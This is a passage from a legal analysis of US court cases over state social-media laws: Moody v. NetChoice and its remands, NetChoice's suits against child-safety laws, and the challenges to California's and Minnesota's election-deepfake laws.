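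Justice Clarence Thomas would have gone further and ended facial challenges. The Constitution limits federal courts to actual cases and controversies, so in his view a judge may decide whether a law is valid for the plaintiff but not for anyone outside the case. No other justice joined his opinion. If the Court adopted his view, a trade association could no longer ask a judge to void a law in all its applications.

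### Why a feed can be protected expression

The Court could have stopped after finding that both appeals courts had used the wrong method. Kagan went on to discuss whether moderation is speech because she expected the Fifth Circuit to repeat its view that it is not, which would distort any new comparison of valid and invalid applications.

Justice Kagan began with *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Court struck down a Florida law giving candidates a right to reply to criticism in newspapers. The law's supporters had argued that a few media empires had too much influence over public opinion, much as critics of social media argue now. The Court had some sympathy with that complaint but held that the state could not override editors' choices about what to print.

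The comparison with newspapers is awkward because Facebook and YouTube publish most of what users submit. Kagan reasoned that they do not lose protection by doing so, relying on *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995). In that case, Massachusetts had tried to make the private organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group. The organisers let in almost anyone else who applied, and the parade had no single message, but the Court unanimously held that they could still refuse the one message they did not want to carry. The platforms do exclude a good deal of content. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of content as hate speech.

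Two other decisions helped the states. In 1980 the Court let California require a shopping mall to admit people handing out leaflets, and in 2006 it ruled against law schools that did not want to host military recruiters. Kagan distinguished both because neither the mall nor the schools were expressing anything through the regulated activity. The test is therefore whether forced access would change the host's own message. Facebook's and YouTube's feeds passed that test because the companies use written standards to decide what to remove, promote or label.

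That left the possibility that Texas had a good enough reason to interfere. Its best precedent was *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*, in which the Court upheld a federal rule that made cable companies carry local television stations. The Court accepted that the rule affected the cable companies' speech, but the government's aim was to preserve local stations for households without cable, whatever opinions those stations broadcast. Texas, by contrast, had openly said it wanted to change the balance of opinions on the platforms. Kagan concluded that this aim could not satisfy even intermediate scrutiny. She wrote that few dangers to free expression are greater than a government trying to impose its own idea of perfect speech.

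Her reasoning lets states regulate more than that warning suggests. She said many aims for regulating social media could pass intermediate scrutiny, and mentioned competition law as one way for a government to widen access to information. A state has a much better chance of regulating a feed if it can show a reason unrelated to the views in it.

Kagan also limited the ruling to feeds that reflect a platform's own standards, and said in a footnote that the Court was not dealing with algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". If an app applies no standards of its own and just shows more cooking videos to anyone who watches them, it is harder to say what message the company is sending. Barrett thought that the Constitution might treat such an algorithm differently, and raised similar doubts about moderation by AI and platforms under foreign control. The distinction later hurt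 NetChoice in its challenge to California's feed restrictions.

### How far the opinion binds other courts

Alito, joined by Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that everything Kagan wrote about feeds was "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and that lower courts need not follow. He saw no reason to discuss Facebook's News Feed yet, because NetChoice might lose its facial challenge even if Texas could not regulate that feed. Thomas added that Kagan had focused on two features of two platforms just after criticising the appeals courts for doing the same. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with Kagan's account of the precedents but did not join her in applying them to the platforms, so the application had five votes.

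Alito is probably right formally, since the Court would have sent the cases back with or without this discussion. But five justices told the Fifth Circuit that it had misunderstood the First Amendment, and a lower court that ignored them would risk another reversal. Kagan's own wording limits the opinion more. She described what the "current record" showed about the two feeds, so a state that uncovers new facts about how they work can ask for a different answer.

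Alito doubted that platforms were comparable to newspapers. Newspaper editors used to edit articles by hand, whereas Facebook and YouTube each produced more than four petabytes of data a day, which he calculated was about 1.3 billion times as much as an issue of *The New York Times*. Nobody could read more than a tiny part of it, and the platforms had not disclosed how their algorithms sorted it. Reddit says that its users do the moderating. Alito and Thomas also wanted the courts to consider whether large platforms are common carriers, businesses such as railways and telephone companies that must serve everyone. The majority did not answer that argument, and the states can still raise it.

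The newspaper comparison does not fail just because platforms are large, since people can decide on a standard and have a machine apply it. Barrett wrote that an algorithm can simply carry out its owners' choice to exclude a message. A more serious problem for the platforms is that only they have the evidence about what their algorithms do.

Both sides could claim a win. NetChoice says that the Court ruled in its favour on its "core First Amendment arguments" and "maintained our injunctions". The first claim is fair, but the second overstates what the Court did, because it threw out the two appeals rulings and did not discuss whether the injunctions should continue. The states avoided a ruling that their laws were void, and the Eleventh Circuit's decision against Florida no longer stood. They also gained a procedural argument against facial challenges to other technology laws, which Mississippi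 used in April 2025 to undo NetChoice's first injunction there. Goldman (2024), writing in the Cato Institute's review of the Supreme Court's term, called the remand anticlimactic but Kagan's opinion a "rousing celebration" of free speech online, and predicted that a final resolution was probably years away.

### Back before Judge Hinkle

The Eleventh Circuit returned the Florida case to Hinkle in August 2024, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Netchoice v. Moody*. NetChoice and CCIA filed a new complaint that November. They kept their facial challenge and added an as-applied claim about their members' websites when those sites "curate and disseminate" other people's posts. They left out messaging, email, ride-sharing and payments to avoid the problems the justices had raised. Hinkle refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, according to WUSF's *Judge rejects Florida's attempt to dismiss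 lawsuit about 2021 social media law* (2025).

After gathering evidence, both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge can grant it only if the important facts are not in dispute. Hinkle refused both requests on 18 June 2026.

Florida had defended its law entirely by arguing that the First Amendment did not apply. It said that algorithms, rather than people, select what each user sees, based on what will keep the user on the platform. Hinkle answered that people write the standards, build them into the algorithms and keep a great deal of material off the platforms, as the evidence showed for all six platforms discussed in the plaintiffs' motion. He also noted that Kagan had protected editorial judgments "influencing" a feed, so a platform's standards need not determine everything in it. He concluded that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation", in which a feed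 reflects both a company's standards and its users' habits.

That did not make every such feed equally safe from regulation. Hinkle thought that a platform devoted mainly to keeping people engaged might face significant rules that would be invalid for other platforms. He would consider the algorithm when deciding whether the state's reasons were good enough, not when deciding whether the First Amendment applied. A state could win under either his approach or the Ninth Circuit's, but platforms start from a stronger position under his, because under the Ninth Circuit's a feed that only responds to users' behaviour is probably not expressive.

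The plaintiffs did not get their ruling either. Hinkle had already found that the law covers more than what people ordinarily call social media, and the evidence still did not settle whether its invalid applications were numerous enough for a facial challenge. Their new claim had the same problem. They had labelled it as-applied, but they wanted a ruling for a whole class of companies engaged in certain activities. The Eleventh Circuit calls this a "quasi-facial" challenge, and a plaintiff must meet the facial standard for any part of it that goes beyond the plaintiff's own circumstances. Hinkle accepted that the provisions the Eleventh Circuit had once rejected were invalid in a substantial number of applications, but he did not think this was enough to decide the claim without a trial.

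The plaintiffs came closest to winning on their claim that two provisions were vague. One requires platforms to apply their standards consistently, and Hinkle worried that a company could face severe penalties because a jury saw two decisions differently. The other bars algorithms that place posts by or about candidates in a "more or less prominent position" than other posts. Every post in a feed is above or below another, so Hinkle wrote that obeying this rule was "literally impossible" unless a platform shut down. Florida replied that the rule only required chronological order, but the text doesn't contain that requirement. Hinkle said a single platform challenging only these two provisions might well have won without a trial. He left the issue for trial because the same witnesses would have to testify about the broader claims anyway.

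Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) blamed the Supreme Court for making such a law go to trial. This is only partly fair, because the trade associations had chosen to bring the broader claims, and Barrett had warned them in 2024 that narrower ones would serve them better. NetChoice's *Another Blow to Florida's SB 7072* presented Hinkle's ruling as the end of Florida's only remaining defence. Hinkle did reject the state's central theory, but the plaintiffs still have the burden of proving that enough of the law is invalid.

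The two groups might also lose the right to sue as associations on behalf of their members. At a hearing ten days before the ruling, Hinkle said a trial was likely unless he reconsidered whether they could do so (Dinzeo, 2026, *Tech challenge to Florida social media law likely headed to trial*). In the ruling, he kept to his earlier view that they could.

The judge had scheduled the trial to begin on 8 September 2026 (Washington County News, *Tech law fight continues into 2026*) and planned to decide the case without a jury (Atkins, 2026, *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*). It is unclear whether the trial took place on time. In June both sides were still observing the 2021 injunction, which the Eleventh Circuit had narrowed, so Florida had not enforced the law's main restrictions five years after passing it.

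### The Texas case

The Texas case has moved more slowly. On 7 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit sent it back to Pitman to collect the missing facts. The judges noted that he had allowed only 30 days for gathering evidence in 2021, after the plaintiffs told him they needed no more. He now has to find out which companies and features HB 20 covers, how their algorithms and human reviewers handle posts, and how much work the duty to explain removals would create for each kind of service. The Fifth Circuit also told him to consider whether NetChoice and CCIA may sue on their members' behalf, and whether he could strike down only parts of the law.

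The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint in January 2025 and another by August. The latter, NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), challenges HB 20's ban on viewpoint-based moderation, several of its disclosure and complaint rules, and part of a newer Texas law, HB 3133. The case was still open at the end of November 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

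## The injunctions against state child-safety laws, 2022 to early 2026

The Florida and Texas laws limited what platforms could remove, but most of the state laws NetChoice has challenged since 2022 are meant to protect children online. Some require age checks and parental consent, some regulate how companies design their services and use data, and Virginia's law limits how long a child may use an app. NetChoice brought similar lawsuits in state after state, and until early 2026 trial judges nearly always sided with it.

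### NetChoice's litigation centre

NetChoice began in 2001 as a trade association defending online businesses against regulation. It sued Maine in 2009 over a law on minors' data and challenged online sales taxes in six states in 2016, according to Pluribus News' *The tech group challenging state efforts to protect kids online*. In March 2023 it opened a litigation centre. Its revenue was $34 million in 2022, but it had only nine full-time employees as of September 2024. Its members now include Google, Meta, Amazon, Discord, Netflix and TikTok (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*).

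Carl Szabo, the group's general counsel, would not tell Pluribus News how it pays for its lawsuits. He said members do not sit on its board or vote on its positions.

The centre often gets involved before a bill passes. In May 2025 it sent Vermont legislators NetChoice's *Legislative Analysis* (2025), a memo that listed constitutional problems in their bill and pointed out that a court had blocked a similar California law. Szabo says the first goal is to "advise and deter" legislators, and that lawsuits are a last resort.

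When NetChoice sues, it reuses its earlier work. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) opens with the accusation that California is "attempting to unconstitutionally regulate minors' access to protected online speech". NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) uses the same words against Georgia. Each win also helps with the next case. When a Virginia judge had to decide in 2026 whether NetChoice could sue on behalf of internet users, she cited its earlier cases in Mississippi, Ohio, Arkansas and Georgia.

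### Age checks and parental consent

Arkansas's Act 689 required social media companies to verify the age of account holders and get a parent's permission for anyone under 18. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked it on 31 August 2023. He was persuaded by an argument largely about adults, who would have to prove their age before reading or posting lawful material because a platform can't tell which users are children without checking everyone. A lawyer quoted in Witley's *Online Age-Check State Laws Run Into Constitutional Headwinds* said the law failed even intermediate scrutiny, the test Arkansas had asked for.

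Arkansas also argued that a platform's decision to admit minors is not expression. The court rejected this argument in its final judgment of 31 March 2025, which made the injunction permanent. The court reasoned that keeping people off a platform "ultimately impacts users' speech", according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026).

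Ohio framed its law as a rule about contracts. Platforms had to get a parent's consent to any contract with a child, including an account's terms of service, or refuse the child access. A trial judge struck the law down on 16 April 2025, but the Sixth Circuit reversed the ruling in 2026. Georgia's SB 351 required parental consent for minors' accounts. A judge blocked it on 26 June 2025 because it burdened platforms' ability to reach both young people and adults. In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026).

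Exemptions caused legal problems for many of these laws. Legislatures wanted to regulate social media without covering every website, so they often exempted sites that mainly carry news, sport, shopping or games. Judges in Arkansas, Georgia and Nebraska held that such exemptions made the laws content-based and therefore subject to strict scrutiny. In September 2024 Judge Robert Shelby reached a similar conclusion about a Utah law that required age checks and strict privacy settings for minors. In a passage that NetChoice quotes, he wrote that Utah's own evidence indicated that parental controls and web filters could also protect children.

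Trial judges could still block a law that left out the exemptions. Florida's HB 3 bars children under 14 from having accounts on platforms with "addictive features" and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. The trial judge found it content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny, but still blocked it as "an extraordinarily blunt instrument". The Eleventh Circuit later suspended his order.

On 15 December 2025 Judge John deGravelles permanently barred Louisiana from enforcing its child-safety law against Meta, YouTube, X and other large platforms. The law required age checks and parental consent for users under 16, and restricted the advertising that platforms could show them. The argument against such laws had become routine by then. "The Court breaks no new ground here," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction* (2025). He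 doubted that the state had shown any harm from targeted advertising in particular, and suggested that it could have let minors opt out.

### Design and data duties

A state can try to avoid the speech problem by regulating the product. Under California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, online services that children were likely to use had to report on whether their design could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content. The law also barred companies from using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being.

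A federal trial judge blocked the code in September 2023. The Ninth Circuit agreed about the reports the code required, reasoning that a company would have to give an opinion on what content harms children and then reduce their exposure to it, so the state was both compelling speech and encouraging censorship. It sent most of the rest back to the trial judge, who blocked the code again on 13 March 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A year later the Ninth Circuit lifted part of that order, as Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reports, but it still found the central limits on data use too vague because a company would have had to judge what was good or bad for each child.

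States do better in court when they regulate the collection of data rather than its use. In a challenge to a 2023 Texas law, a trial judge did not see how a ban on collecting minors' personal information burdened speech, according to the Congressional Research Service. But he blocked the law's requirement to filter out material promoting self-harm, drug abuse and other dangers, calling it "as content based as it gets".

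Arkansas tried another approach in Act 901, which made platforms liable for any design, algorithm or feature that they knew, or should have known, would cause a user to buy illegal drugs, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. The state argued that the law was not content-based because liability depended on the result, not on what the user saw.

The trial court considered different features separately, as the Congressional Research Service describes in detail. A platform could replace infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts, with a button to load more. Users could still reach the same posts, so a ban on infinite scroll was probably constitutional. However, people use likes, shares and comments to communicate, so a platform that removed them because they were addictive for some would limit everyone else's speech.

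The court was more troubled by the rules on drugs, eating disorders and suicide. The surest way for a platform to avoid causing an eating disorder is to hide posts about dieting and weight. The rule did not mention any topic, but a company would have to censor by topic to obey it. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that platforms would have to suppress material that was harmless to most users to protect a few who were especially susceptible. The rule also did not cover similar material in other media. The court held that the addiction ban failed under either strict or intermediate scrutiny.

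The judge blocked Act 901 on 15 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that he found the law prohibited too much protected speech relative to its legitimate applications. The Supreme Court had asked for that comparison in *Moody*. His reasoning suggests that Arkansas might have kept a narrower law that only banned infinite scroll for minors.

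### Virginia's one-hour limit

A judge considered all these arguments in the case over Virginia's SB 854. The General Assembly passed the bill unanimously, and the governor signed it on 2 May 2025. The law required social media platforms to use commercially reasonable methods to find out which users were under 16, and to limit those users to one hour a day on each app unless a parent changed the limit. The attorney general could seek $7,500 for each violation, but first had to give the company 30 days to fix the problem.

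NetChoice sued on 17 November 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Judge Patricia Giles of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia heard the case on 16 January and granted a preliminary injunction on 27 February (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). The law had been in force for eight weeks by then, but the notice period prevented the state from suing anyone before 31 January.

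The attorney general first argued that NetChoice had no standing because SB 854 covers many different platforms and the judge would need evidence from each. Giles replied that this would be true of an as-applied challenge, but that NetChoice had brought a facial one. She also let NetChoice assert the rights of its members' users, relying on *Brown*, in which trade associations for the video game industry had in effect defended the rights of young players.

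The parties next disputed how to judge a facial challenge. The attorney general argued, citing *Moody*, that NetChoice had to show that the law's invalid applications substantially outweighed the valid ones. NetChoice said it was making a different claim, that the law's definition of a social media platform made it invalid in every application. Giles agreed with NetChoice and did not weigh the invalid applications against the valid ones.

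This is the most vulnerable part of her opinion. NetChoice had chosen the standard that is harder in principle, since a single valid application of the law would defeat the claim. In practice, though, the choice meant that NetChoice did not have to produce the kind of record it had lacked in Mississippi, where it lost the first injunction for that reason.

Giles then had to choose a level of scrutiny. Virginia said the law was content-neutral because children could spend their hour on anything. But the definition left out services that consist mainly of news, sport, entertainment, online shopping or material chosen by the provider, as well as interactive games. Giles compared this to *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a town's sign rules because they treated political signs differently from other signs. An official enforcing SB 854 would likewise have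 to look at what a service carried.

The state had also explained that it favoured material chosen by the provider because it considered watching many episodes of the children's cartoon *Bluey* less dangerous than endlessly scrolling through Instagram. Giles treated this as a preference for some speakers because of what they say, so she applied strict scrutiny.

NetChoice conceded that Virginia had an interest in protecting children, and Giles found that interest compelling. NetChoice did not dispute the evidence of a paediatrician who described how notifications, likes and infinite scroll hold children's attention, and who linked heavy use to anxiety, depression and self-harm. The case therefore turned on tailoring, and Giles found several problems:

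- **Adults:** everyone would have to show their age before using lawful material.
- **Similar speech:** a child could watch more than an hour of religious programming on a streaming service, but would need a parent's permission to finish a long church service on YouTube.
- **Parents' role:** the state may enforce a limit that parents have set, but it may not set one itself and leave parents to lift it.
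- **Alternatives:** parents could restrict phones, as Virginia's schools already do, and the state could advertise the controls that exist.

Virginia replied that parents were not using those controls. Giles answered that the question was whether a less restrictive alternative existed, not whether SB 854 would work. Her answer is incomplete, because an alternative has to serve the state's purpose, and a control that parents ignore may not. She suggested an advertising campaign, which partly addresses this problem, but she cited no evidence that a campaign would change what parents do.

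She added that the law would probably fail intermediate scrutiny as well. Virginia said the law was meant to fight addiction, but it exempted games, even though the World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder. The exemption therefore counted against the state both as a content preference and as a gap in its protection of children.

Finally, the attorney general argued that NetChoice could not be facing irreparable harm because it had waited six months to sue. Giles found that the wait had not harmed the state, since NetChoice filed 75 days before the law became enforceable. Virginia appealed within days, according to NetChoice.

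### The record in the trial courts

By Pluribus News' count, NetChoice filed ten suits between 2021 and September 2024 against new state laws, most of them about social media and children's safety, and won preliminary injunctions from trial judges in nine. NetChoice (2025) lists ten more cases filed in 2025 and four permanent injunctions won that year. Three of those injunctions concerned children, and the fourth voided a Maryland rule that stopped companies from telling customers that a tax on digital advertising had raised their prices.

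A more independent count by the Congressional Research Service, dated 24 August 2026, covers laws that restrict minors' access to social media. It lists trial rulings for the challengers in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, Nebraska, Ohio and Virginia. The injunctions in Florida and Utah bring the total to nine states. The only loss it lists for them is in Tennessee, where a judge refused a preliminary injunction on 18 June 2025 because NetChoice had not shown irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law was valid.

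NetChoice's nine-to-one record is remarkable, but it somewhat overstates the group's success because NetChoice chooses which laws to challenge. Mealey's *Status Of State Laws Monitoring Minors’ Social Media Access And Related Litigation* (2025) counted 18 states with such laws in September 2025, and only ten of them were in court. The tally also leaves out cases on personalised feeds, where the technology companies have done worse, as in the challenge to California's feed law.

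Legislatures can respond to an injunction by passing another law. After losing Act 689 in court, Arkansas passed Act 900, which also regulates minors' use of social media. In April 2026, a judge blocked its enforcement against NetChoice's members, partly because its rules on addictive practices were probably too vague, according to Mealey's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law* (2026).

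### New York and Vermont, November 2026

NetChoice opened two more cases in late November 2026. In New York it is challenging the SAFE for Kids Act, whose rules take effect on 25 January 2027. Platforms will have to establish that a user is at least 18, or get a parent's consent, before showing a feed based on information about the user or the device. They will also need a parent's consent to send minors notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label* (Mion, 2026) reports that NetChoice had already sued over the state's separate law on warning labels.

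NetChoice argues in its complaint of 23 November that New York is interfering with how platforms arrange speech, and that adults will have to give up privacy to keep their feeds, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). New York has prepared for the privacy argument by requiring platforms to offer a way to prove age without a government ID and restricting what they may do with the information. Children may still be able to see posts from accounts they follow and search for others without a parent's consent. New York can therefore argue that it restricts a method of delivering posts while leaving the posts available, an argument Virginia could not make about its time limit.

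Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to assess whether minors are likely to use their service, estimate users' ages by "proportionate" means, and meet a duty of care when designing the service and using data. Attorney General Charity Clark told legislators in 2025 that Vermont had learned from California's mistakes, according to NHPR's *Hoping to protect kids from Big Tech, Vermont lawmakers pass ‘Kids Code’* (2025).

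NetChoice says that the standard for age checks remains unclear even after the attorney general published final rules in October. It also argues, according to Sugue, that a ban on using minors' information to tailor a service could stop companies from finding and removing underage accounts. That would be an odd result for a child-safety law, though a judge might well read the ban more narrowly. The exemption for businesses whose main purpose is journalism may be a bigger risk for Vermont, given how judges elsewhere have treated exemptions based on content.

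### Whose interests the suits serve

NetChoice says that it defends everyone's right to speak and read online, and civil-liberties groups have supported it in court. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a brief against Arkansas's Act 689. ACLU lawyer Vera Eidelman told Witley that age checks take away users' anonymity and burden adults' speech in the name of protecting children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made similar arguments against Mississippi's law and added that the checks would endanger people's personal data. EFF says the trial judge agreed with its brief.

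State officials see the lawsuits as businesses defending their profits. In a December 2025 brief supporting Arkansas, 33 states and the District of Columbia wrote that platforms had enlisted NetChoice to "fight all efforts to regulate their business practices", as quoted in Biometric Update's *NetChoice keeps fighting Arkansas efforts to regulate youth access to social media*. California's attorney general's office said that companies aim addictive features at children "solely to increase their profits", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. Common Sense Media (2024), a children's advocacy group, made much the same charge when NetChoice challenged California's feed law.

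State politicians have also complained about the industry's tactics. Jordan Teuscher, a Republican legislator in Utah, told Pluribus News that companies such as Meta and Google offer to cooperate while their trade association attacks the bill. Jon Husted, then Ohio's lieutenant governor, accused NetChoice of suing "at the 11th hour" after the state had tried to work with it. Vermont's legislators, at least, had warning, because they received the litigation centre's memo 18 months before the suit.

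The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that usually sides with the states in these cases, argues that NetChoice's influence comes from threatening to sue legislators who pass laws the industry dislikes. Szabo himself says something similar about deterring bad bills. EPIC's *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* also says that NetChoice keeps repeating losing arguments. Those arguments have in fact mostly won in trial courts, though they have fared worse on appeal.

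Both accounts of the campaign can be true, and which one fits better depends on the law. Adults lose anonymity under a universal age check whether or not Meta also loses young customers, and groups that do not sell advertising also object to that loss of anonymity. The free-speech argument is weaker for features such as infinite scroll. The Arkansas court found that users would lose little or no speech without it. A platform that earns money from the time people spend there could lose substantial revenue.

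## Election-deepfake laws in court, 2024 to 2026

A deepfake is a convincing image, recording or video of a person saying or doing something they never said or did. Political satirists brought the main lawsuits over election deepfakes, and two platforms joined them, whereas trade associations brought most of the child-safety cases.

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then the vice president and a presidential candidate. In it, an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls put the word "parody" in the title, but Elon Musk shared the video without saying it was a parody, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that manipulating a voice in such an advertisement should be illegal. He signed two bills on election deepfakes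 on 17 September. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent him.

### What California required

AB 2839 barred people from knowingly, and with malice, distributing a realistic fake of a candidate in the 120 days before an election if the fake was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result, and the ban on those continued until 60 days after the election. Anyone who received such material could sue for damages. Candidates could post deepfakes of themselves, and anyone could post satire or parody, if they labeled the material as manipulated.

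AB 2655 would have required large online platforms to block deceptive content about candidates, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The law would also have required them to label some other fabricated election material.

The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour, filed their own suit on 30 September 2024. The video platform Rumble and X Corp., which ran Musk's social network, challenged AB 2655. Judge John Mendez of the federal trial court in Sacramento handled all the cases and decided the challenges to the two laws on different grounds.

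### Why the First Amendment protects false political speech

California argued that the First Amendment does not protect knowing falsehoods that cause real harm. The leading case on false speech is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal. The justices in the majority did not agree on a single opinion, but they refused to withdraw protection from speech just because it was false. The government can still punish some lies, such as defamation, fraud and impersonating a federal officer, though most of these cases require proof of a specific harm.

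The main reason for protecting lies is distrust of whoever would decide what is false. Even Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in *Alvarez*, warned that on some subjects it is "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth". Mendez thought elections were such a subject, because officials could use the power to decide what is false for political ends.

The judge blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, 15 days after Kohls sued. In the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024), he reasoned that the law went well beyond defamation because it did not require actual harm. A fake could violate it without damaging anyone's reputation if it might cost a candidate votes. He thought even an AI-generated estimate of voter turnout might break the law's rule against undermining confidence in an election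 result.

Mendez also cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to argue that the First Amendment protects even deliberate lies about the government. This argument is weaker, because under *Sullivan* a public official can win damages for a defamatory statement that the speaker knew was false, and AB 2839 required both knowledge and malice. A deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe could well be unprotected, but California's law was hard to defend because it covered so much other speech.

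On 29 August 2025, the judge in *Kohls v. Bonta*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, made his ruling permanent. He found that AB 2839 was content-based because it singled out election topics, and that it favoured one viewpoint because it banned deepfakes that made a candidate look bad but allowed those that made her look good. He applied strict scrutiny, which both sides accepted as the minimum standard.

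California showed a compelling interest. Its evidence included robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But the state also had to prove that less restrictive measures would fail, and Mendez named several it could have tried. It could have banned false statements about when, where or how to vote, or limited the law to falsehoods that actually cause voter interference or intimidation. Either law might still cover a robocall like the one in New Hampshire. The state could also have let only candidates sue, and only over unprotected speech that had harmed them.

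The two sides also disagreed about whether corrections work. California's expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for a government to counter. The plaintiffs' expert cited Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts on X, and Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs because the burden of proof was on the state. He did not discuss whether such corrections reach voters who have already seen a deepfake.

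California asked Judge Mendez to weigh the law's valid applications against its invalid ones, as *Moody* requires in a facial challenge. He replied that he did not need to, because a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time an official applies it. Judge Giles took a similar shortcut in Virginia six months later, but Mendez had stronger legal support for his, because the Supreme Court has held that valid applications cannot save a law that discriminates by viewpoint.

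### Parody and the required label

The state said satirists had nothing to fear, because nobody would mistake a parody for an authentic record. But its lawyers had argued earlier that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. When Mendez asked them at the 2025 hearing whether AB 2839 covered that video, they took no position. He cited this when he held that the law was also too vague, since a satirist could hardly be expected to classify a video that the state's own lawyers could not.

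The wording about "electoral prospects" had the same problem. Mendez gave the example of a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might win her some votes and lose her others, so its maker could not know in advance whether it was legal.

The exemption for labelled parody did not save the law, because Mendez treated the label as compelled speech. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". The label had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text, and on Kohls's video it would have filled the frame. California could not rely on the more lenient tests for commercial disclosures, because the video was not commercial speech and the label would have drowned out the video's message anyway.

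In 2024 Mendez wrote that narrower labelling requirements might be valid, and he left in force a rule that required audio recordings to include a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between. In 2025 he struck down that rule as well, because it applied to candidates who portrayed themselves and not to other speakers. California also offered to give up the rule on the label's letter size. Without the ban, however, the rest of the law would have required a label on satire but not on a deepfake meant to deceive. A modest label on all deceptive election media would avoid that inconsistency, although Mendez would probably still apply strict scrutiny to it.

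The first injunction had barred the state from enforcing most of AB 2839 against anyone. The final one protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert. It also binds only state officials, and AB 2839 allows private viewers to sue. Another satirist could therefore still be sued, though Mendez's opinion would be a strong defence.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and overrides state laws that conflict with that protection. The platforms argued that AB 2655 treated them as publishers of their users' deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Mendez agreed on 5 August 2025. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* quotes him as saying that "no parts" of the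 law could be salvaged.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects X Corp. and Rumble but leaves their free-speech claims undecided. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any other platform, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Under the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that promise ends if an appeals court throws out the judgment.

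A win under Section 230 is less durable than a win under the First Amendment, because Congress could amend the statute to allow laws like AB 2655. It also helps fewer people, because Section 230 protects a platform from liability for Kohls's video but not Kohls himself.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its arguments in January 2026. The satirists and Rumble replied in March with Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). If the state wins, the case could return to Mendez to decide the speech claims. His opinion on AB 2839 suggests the platforms would have a good chance of winning those claims.

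### Minnesota: standing and delay

Minnesota's law has survived so far, but no court has ruled that it is constitutional. Since 2023, the law has made it a crime to distribute a deepfake shortly before an election, without the depicted person's consent, in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. The deepfake must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe it. The maximum prison term is normally 90 days, or five years in aggravated cases. Under a 2024 amendment, a state or local candidate convicted of the crime also forfeits the nomination or office.

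The Minnesota law is harsher than California's but narrower in some respects. It requires intent to affect the election, and ordinary viewers cannot sue under it. It covers fakes meant to help a candidate as well as those meant to hurt one, so it is less open to the charge of viewpoint discrimination.

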